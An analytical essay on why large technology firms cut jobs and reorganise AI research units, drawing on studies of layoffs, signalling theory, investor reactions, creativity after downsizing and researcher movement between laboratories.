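The cost of compute explains company-wide layoffs better than it explains cuts to research units. Meta's company-wide layoffs in May 2026 saved enough to affect profit noticeably, while cutting 600 jobs in its AI division in 2025 saved very little compared with the company's capital expenditure.

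Evidence from a wider group of companies supports this. Goldman Sachs analysts compared companies that had recently announced layoffs with similar companies in the same industries (Clifford, 2025, *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising*). Capital expenditure, debt and interest costs had grown faster at the companies cutting staff, and profit had grown more slowly. But a company struggling for reasons unrelated to AI also borrows more and cuts jobs, so the comparison can't show that AI spending was the cause.

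The timing of layoffs helps to distinguish those that fund AI from those in which AI replaces workers. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) describes a study by Mark Ma, who researches how technology changes business, and his colleagues. They examined hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by American public companies over five years. Both became more frequent, but this is weak evidence of a link because many things rose in those years. However, some of the companies began laying people off before they invested, to free up capital, so the AI they had not yet paid for can't have taken over those jobs.

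If agents were doing the work of dismissed staff, the firms with the best agents should be cutting the most jobs. OpenAI relies heavily on agents, yet it has mostly moved researchers between teams instead of dismissing them. At Meta, the growth in new features was far too small to justify the deepest cuts that managers considered. Clifford recounts that Klarna, a payments company, stopped hiring because of AI but started again in 2025 so that customers could always reach a person. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so they may soon explain more job cuts.

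Claims about speed are harder to test. Amazon's October 2025 cuts fell mostly on middle managers, which would be expected if the aim was to remove layers of management. Meta's AI division released new models quickly in 2026, but the group that built the main ones had lost nobody in Meta's own October 2025 cuts.

Within research units, a change of direction best explains which researchers lose their jobs. Meta closed a protein team that cost almost nothing and protected the most expensive researchers it had ever hired, which is the opposite of what a manager would do to save money. Microsoft's closure of its Silicon Valley laboratory in 2014 does not fit this explanation well, because the work there was close to the company's new strategy.

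Amazon announced its October 2025 cuts two days before it spoke to investors, and Meta announced its May 2026 cuts about a week before its quarterly results. This timing is only weak evidence that the firms were sending investors a message, since firms settle their budgets at those times and have to report large severance costs anyway. xAI was a private company when it dismissed 500 annotators, and the news came out through the press.

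A single decision can have several explanations. In 2026, the profit forecast probably had the most influence on how many jobs Meta cut, while the company's priorities determined which teams gained staff.

### Which moves are hard to fake

Any chief executive can write in a memo that AI is the company's future. A costly signal, by contrast, is an action that conveys information because someone in a different position would lose more than they gained by copying it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses the example of education to show when such signals work.

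In Spence's example, an employer can't tell less productive applicants, who are worth 1 to it, from more productive ones, who are worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but *y* units of it cost a less productive person *y* and a more productive person only *y*/2, because more productive people find studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and 1 to everyone else.

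Meeting the education requirement, *y*\*, raises anyone's pay by 1. It costs a less productive person *y*\* and a more productive person *y*\*/2, so any requirement between 1 and 2 leads only the more productive to study. At 1.5, they gain 0.25 by studying, while the others would lose 0.5. The signal works because the costs differ. If they were the same, both groups would make the same choice and the employer couldn't tell them apart.

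Spence also found stable outcomes in which everyone acquires a useless signal. Suppose half the applicants belong to each group, and the employer pays 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone without. Everyone gets the 0.4 units because the extra 0.5 in pay exceeds the cost. The employer then pays 1.5 for a workforce worth 1.5 on average, and has no reason to change the rule.

Investors may also no longer be able to tell from capital expenditure which of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft is most committed to frontier models, because all four have enormous budgets.

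A long data-centre lease can still be evidence that a firm is committed to training large models. In a hypothetical case, one firm will certainly be training them in ten years and another may give up in two. Each can sign a $10 billion lease, and each would gain $3 billion if recruits and investors believed it was committed.

| Invented case | Committed firm | Doubtful firm | Doubtful firm when compute is scarce |
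|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the lease | $10bn | $10bn | $10bn |
| Value from using or subletting the site | $9bn | $4bn | $8.5bn |
| Net cost of signing | $1bn | $6bn | $1.5bn |
| Gain from being believed | $3bn | $3bn | $3bn |
| Does it sign? | Yes | No | Yes |

In a normal market, only a committed firm signs a data-centre lease. When compute is scarce, a firm with doubts also signs because it can sublet the site at a good price, so the lease is weak evidence of commitment. Such deals are possible: in May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all the capacity of xAI's first large data centre. A commitment is more convincing if the firm would lose money by leaving, as Meta might at its Hyperion site because of its guarantee to investors.

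By comparison, a firm gives up almost nothing when it issues a memo or a new job title. When Google called Jeff Dean's new post in 2023 an "elevated role", outsiders learned little about how much power he would have. But such statements still have some value. Spence assumed that his applicants entered the market too rarely to build a reputation, while a large firm addresses its investors every quarter and its staff every week, so it can build one. Zuckerberg gave up little by saying that he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026, but if he then ordered some, employees would stop believing his next assurance.

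Investors can't tell from a layoff announcement alone whether a firm's AI agents can do the work of the people it dismisses or the firm is short of cash. If the agents can do the work, the firm loses little output, whereas a firm that is short of cash may have to make the cuts even if it loses a lot.

How a firm allocates its chips would reveal the most about its strategy, because it can't use chips for advertising or rent them out once it gives them to a research team. Outsiders rarely see these allocations. OpenAI gave up no chips simply by promising 20% of its compute to safety research in 2023, though the promise looked like a strong commitment. Recruits are in a better position than investors, because a researcher with several offers can ask for a written commitment to a fixed amount of compute.

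### How investors respond to job cuts

If managers cut staff to please shareholders, share prices should rise when they announce the cuts. The largest historical test, *The Changing Relationship Between Job Loss Announcements and Stock Prices* (Farber and Hallock, 2008), covers 4,273 announcements by large American firms. It estimates how each firm's shares normally moved with the market, using the period from 60 to 30 trading days before each announcement. It then measures how far the shares departed from that pattern over three days around the announcement.

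| Period | Average change beyond the market's | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | −0.59% | 0.11 |
| 1980s | −0.24% | 0.12 |
| 1990s | −0.06% | 0.15 |

Investors disliked layoffs in the 1970s but were roughly indifferent to them by the 1990s. Over that period, the reasons firms gave for cutting jobs shifted from falling sales towards efficiency, but Farber and Hallock found that this shift explained almost none of the change in how share prices reacted.

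An average near zero can hide large gains and losses. *Competitors' Stock Price Reaction to Mass Layoff Announcements*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reports that shares rose at 40% to 50% of firms after they announced layoffs. Investors also mostly treated a layoff as news about the whole industry. For example, if Meta's cuts revealed weak demand for advertising, Google's shares should fall too, even though Google might gain from a weaker competitor.

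Recent results are no more encouraging for managers. In the Goldman Sachs analysis that Clifford describes, shares fell by an average of 2% when companies attributed layoffs to harmless causes such as automation, and by more when they cited restructuring. The analysts thought investors did not believe the explanation. Ma found that share prices barely changed on average after AI-related layoffs, with some clear exceptions such as the payments company Block, whose shares jumped.

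CNBC's popular count of 23 large companies that had linked layoffs to AI is less useful. Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026) reports that 13 of them were trading below their announcement-day price as of 15 May. If each share independently had an even chance of falling, 13 or more would fall about a third of the time. The average fall of 25% covers only the companies that fell, and the count doesn't allow for market-wide movements. TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥？* (2026) reports that the consultancy Gartner found no improvement in the return on AI investment from layoffs.

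The three-day method works poorly for the AI firms. In the historical study, half of the layoff announcements that gave a number involved 700 workers or fewer, and many announcements concerned factories. The method also assumes that investors learn of a layoff around the day the newspaper prints it, but Meta's shares rose in March 2026, when Reuters reported possible cuts, more than a month before the company confirmed any. Alphabet's shares fell on the day Google changed DeepMind's leaders, but the fall also reflected Dean's departure. On this evidence, managers had little reason to expect much reward from investors, though they may well have hoped to impress them.

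### Layoffs that firms blame on AI

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count includes only cuts that a company announced and explicitly attributed to AI, so it misses hiring freezes, unadvertised vacancies and teams that shrank as people left. In June the bank used its model to estimate AI's net effect at about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in the affected industries.

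Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, keeps a separate count of AI layoffs. Moadel (2026), in *AI Layoffs Already Have Surpassed Last Year's Total*, reported more than 87,000 in the first five months of 2026. Of these, 38,579 came in May, making up 40% of all the job cuts that employers announced that month. By October the monthly figure had dropped to 1,265, the lowest of the year.

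AI agents improved over those months, so the count should have risen if it were driven by what the technology can do. Part of the fall may be chance, because a few very large employers can make up most of a month's total. But employers also changed the reasons they gave, and "market and economic conditions" overtook AI as the most common one in 2026.

Many critics think firms use AI as an excuse, or "AI washing". A manager who hired too many people or lost customers would rather talk about new technology than about a mistake. The critics have some support from an Atlanta Federal Reserve study, cited by Ma, in which about 90% of executives thought AI had not yet raised their company's productivity. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, is also cautious about blaming automation, and quotes Goldman Sachs's finding in August that the effects were "limited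 to a narrow set of industries and workers". The effects are clearest in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Still, a company can automate its customer service without its executives noticing any change in total productivity.

Some firms have a reason to hide automation instead. Amazon's Andy Jassy linked AI to a smaller workforce when he spoke to staff, but not when he explained the cuts to investors. Amazon's 30,000 job cuts equal 14% of Goldman Sachs's total, so a count can change a lot depending on which of Jassy's statements the person counting accepts.

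The phrase "because of AI" is also unclear. Lichtenberg quotes Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm as saying in April that AI was replacing "the money for those roles", whether or not it was replacing the individual jobs. Meta's May layoffs count as AI layoffs if the term includes cuts made to pay for data centres, but many of them don't if an agent has to be doing the dismissed person's work. A total that combines both kinds of layoff can't show whether AI is replacing people.

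The counts may become harder to interpret in a recession. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports Briggs's finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, many will attribute layoffs to weak demand even though AI had already made the jobs unnecessary, and the official reasons will understate AI's part. None of these totals is a good guide to research units, which employ a tiny share of the workers involved.

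### What happens to the people who stay

In *Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity During Downsizing*, the psychologists Amabile and Conti (1999) studied an American electronics company with more than 30,000 employees before, during and after a large round of job cuts. By luck, they had surveyed its staff in January 1993, four months before the company announced the cuts. They surveyed new random samples in July and December 1994 and in May 1995, and received 754 responses in all.

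Employees rated the creativity of their workplace on a four-point scale. The average fell from 2.73 to 2.35 midway through the cuts and had recovered only to 2.54 five months after they ended. Productivity ratings also fell but had almost returned to their old level by then, so a manager who tracked only productivity would have missed the remaining drop in creativity.

Employees also reported 24% fewer inventions to the company. The workforce shrank by about 15%, so reported inventions per remaining employee fell by about 11%. Patent applications fell by only 12%, but they take longer to prepare, so the effect would appear later.

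Staff who expected further cuts in their department, or whose close colleagues had changed, gave lower ratings for creativity. Past cuts in their department had no clear effect of their own. Together, these measures explained only 4% of the differences between individuals' ratings.

The study covered one company in financial trouble, the creativity scores were employees' own opinions, and fewer than half of the people approached replied. Each sample also contained different people, and the most creative may have left. Unlike the company's staff, AI researchers can usually find another job within weeks, so they have less reason to fear a layoff and will leave more readily.

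Amabile and Conti advised managers to finish cuts quickly and then promise a pause. Meta was too slow in 2026, when employees waited from March to May to learn who would lose their jobs. Zuckerberg's assurance afterwards was closer to what Amabile and Conti advised.

Job security can also discourage new ideas. *The Paradox of Inventors' Job Security*, by Wehrheim, Melero and Palomeras, found that inventors with stronger protection from dismissal relied more on their employer's existing technology and produced less novel inventions. Protected inventors had more reason to learn skills that were useful only at their company. AI laboratories, if anything, have the opposite problem, because their researchers change employers so often.

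Managers may also lay off the wrong people. *Creativity during threat to organizational survival* found in three studies that employees with radical ideas were more likely to lose their jobs in a downsizing, while those who made small improvements tended to keep them. Managers under pressure judged people more rigidly. Meta cut long-term research and spared its language-model builders, which fits this pattern, although those builders were also working on the company's most urgent problem.

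### When an important colleague leaves

What a team loses when one person leaves is hard to measure, because people often leave when a project is already failing. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2015) avoids this problem by studying the early deaths of 4,714 American inventors. It compares what happened to their former collaborators and to the collaborators of similar inventors who lived. If the two groups were on the same trend before the death, a gap that appears afterwards is probably caused by it.

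Eight years later, the surviving collaborators earned 4% less than they otherwise would have and had produced 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations from later patents. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) found that the effect came from close-knit teams, not mainly from disruption at the firm. People on these teams had learned over years to work together productively, and the survivors couldn't easily replace that.

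Baghai, Silva and Ye found a similar result for bankruptcies in *Teams and Bankruptcy*. Inventors who depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents after their firm failed, but those who moved to a new firm together became more productive. This supports hiring colleagues together, as in the licence-and-hire deals of 2024, when Microsoft took on most of Inflection's staff at once. Meta's first eleven recruits in 2025 came from several competitors, so many of them had to learn to work with each other.

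The 15% loss is a poor forecast for an AI laboratory. Large teams build frontier models, so one person's absence may matter less than it does in a group of three inventors. The loss also builds up over eight years, and most of today's training methods will be obsolete by then. But a resignation could do more harm, because the researcher can take unwritten knowledge to a competitor. The studies of inventors are probably a better guide to small groups with unusual skills, such as the few people who understand why a large training run keeps failing.

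### Why a better model proves little

Firms tend to reorganise after bad results, and the next result would often have been better anyway. Suppose a laboratory's models normally score 10 points below the best model. Luck adds 5 points to each model's score, subtracts 5 or makes no difference, with equal probability. The managers reorganise only after bad luck, when the laboratory is 15 points behind. The next model will be 10 points behind on average, even if the reorganisation has no effect.

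They also double the laboratory's compute, and the next model uses training methods that the staff had begun to develop before the reorganisation.

| Cause of the change in the next model | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Luck returns to its average | +5 |
| Methods already in development | +2 |
| Twice the compute | +3 |
| The reorganisation itself | −1 |
| Total | +9 |

The laboratory is now only 6 points behind. Its managers would naturally take credit for the improvement, although their reorganisation made the model slightly worse.

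Training time also makes it harder to tell whether a reorganisation led to a new model. If a laboratory spends three months on the main training run and another three on further training and tests, a model released five months after a reorganisation was already a month into its main run when the reorganisation happened. This is another reason not to credit Meta's October 2025 cuts with Muse Spark, which came out less than six months later.

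A fairer test would compare the laboratory with a similar one that had an equally bad result and got the same extra compute but kept its structure. In this invented case, luck alone would make the gap between the two laboratories' next models vary with a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, so detecting a real effect of 2 points with reasonable confidence would take about 33 such pairs. There are far fewer frontier laboratories than that, and most of them have reorganised at least once.

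Smaller outcomes are easier to judge. A firm that merges two teams to avoid training two similar models can check whether it now trains one. It can also measure how long researchers wait for chips, or how many of the people it meant to keep remain after a year. The firm would then know what it had changed, even if the reorganisation passed all these tests and still failed to produce a good model.

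### Where the researchers went

| Who left | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix | Meta, 2023 | Mistral, which they co-founded |
| Members of the protein team | Meta, 2023 | EvolutionaryScale, which they founded |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, 2024 | Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded |
| Joelle Pineau | Meta, 2025 | Cohere, a Canadian company that builds models for businesses |
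| Ruoming Pang | Apple, 2025 | Meta |
| Yann LeCun and several colleagues | Meta, from 2025 | AMI Labs |
| Yao Shunyu | OpenAI, 2025 | Tencent |
| Noam Shazeer | Google, 2026 | OpenAI |
| Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat | Google, 2026 | Discovery Loop, which they co-founded |

The companies that departing researchers start are a useful guide to what their old employers gave up. Meta's protein researchers went on working on proteins, and LeCun on world models. Investors were willing to fund both lines of research after Meta had put them aside, so the researchers hadn't simply run out of good ideas. Mistral is different, because Meta was still building language models when Mistral's founders left. Researchers who joined large competitors mostly continued much the same work.

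Most of these people resigned, and several were among the most sought-after in the field. Research suggests that competitors can gain from layoffs too. *Creative Destruction?*, a study that links American patents to job histories on LinkedIn, finds that inventors produced more patents and received more citations after their firms hired inventors who had lost their jobs elsewhere. The gains appeared quickly and lasted for several years.

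Smaller companies may benefit as well. *Thy Bust, My Boom*, by Bai, Li and Ma, reports that after the dot-com crash, businesses outside technology grew in the regions where technology firms had laid people off. The growth was strongest among those with fewer than 50 employees, and some that hired skilled technology workers became more productive in the long run. A former Meta engineer could likewise make a hospital or a bank more productive. But a small company can't use someone whose skill is training enormous models unless it can also rent thousands of chips.

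Knowledge moves especially easily between Californian laboratories because state law voids most non-compete agreements. Departing researchers must still keep trade secrets, but they remember which experiments failed. When a firm dismisses 600 people from its AI division, competitors can therefore learn from those they hire, though most of what they learn will be minor.

Industry consolidation could eventually reduce this movement. He and Xue (2026), in *Talent-Consolidating Mergers*, found that inventors earned less, changed jobs less and produced fewer patents when mergers left them with far fewer possible employers in already concentrated markets. The licence-and-hire deals of 2024 removed three employers from a small market. Leading AI researchers have not suffered so far, judging by their pay in 2025 and the number of new companies. Less famous researchers are more exposed because they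 can't raise a billion dollars to start a company.

### Did competitors copy each other?

Firms often announced similar changes close together. Microsoft and Google announced large layoffs two days apart in January 2023, and Amazon followed Meta by six days in October 2025. Large layoffs take months to plan, so the later firm in each pair cannot have copied the decision, but it may have copied the timing, since a layoff attracts less blame when others are doing the same. The firms also faced the same slowdown in 2023 and the same rise in chip costs in 2025.

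If firms copied any structure from each other, it was probably the single model-building group. Google combined its laboratories in 2023, Meta gathered its AI teams in 2025, and in December 2025 both Amazon and Tencent put models and infrastructure under one person. The firms may also have made these changes independently, since training runs are so expensive that every firm has the same reason to concentrate its chips. Google's success with Gemini in late 2025 was an obvious example to follow, but Amazon and Tencent acted within weeks of Gemini 3's release, which left little time to study it.

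Technology firms have not settled on where to put their AI research units, as Alibaba and Microsoft showed by making opposite moves in March 2026. Competitors can read about a new structure in a leaked memo within a day, but they are no better able than other outsiders to judge whether it works.
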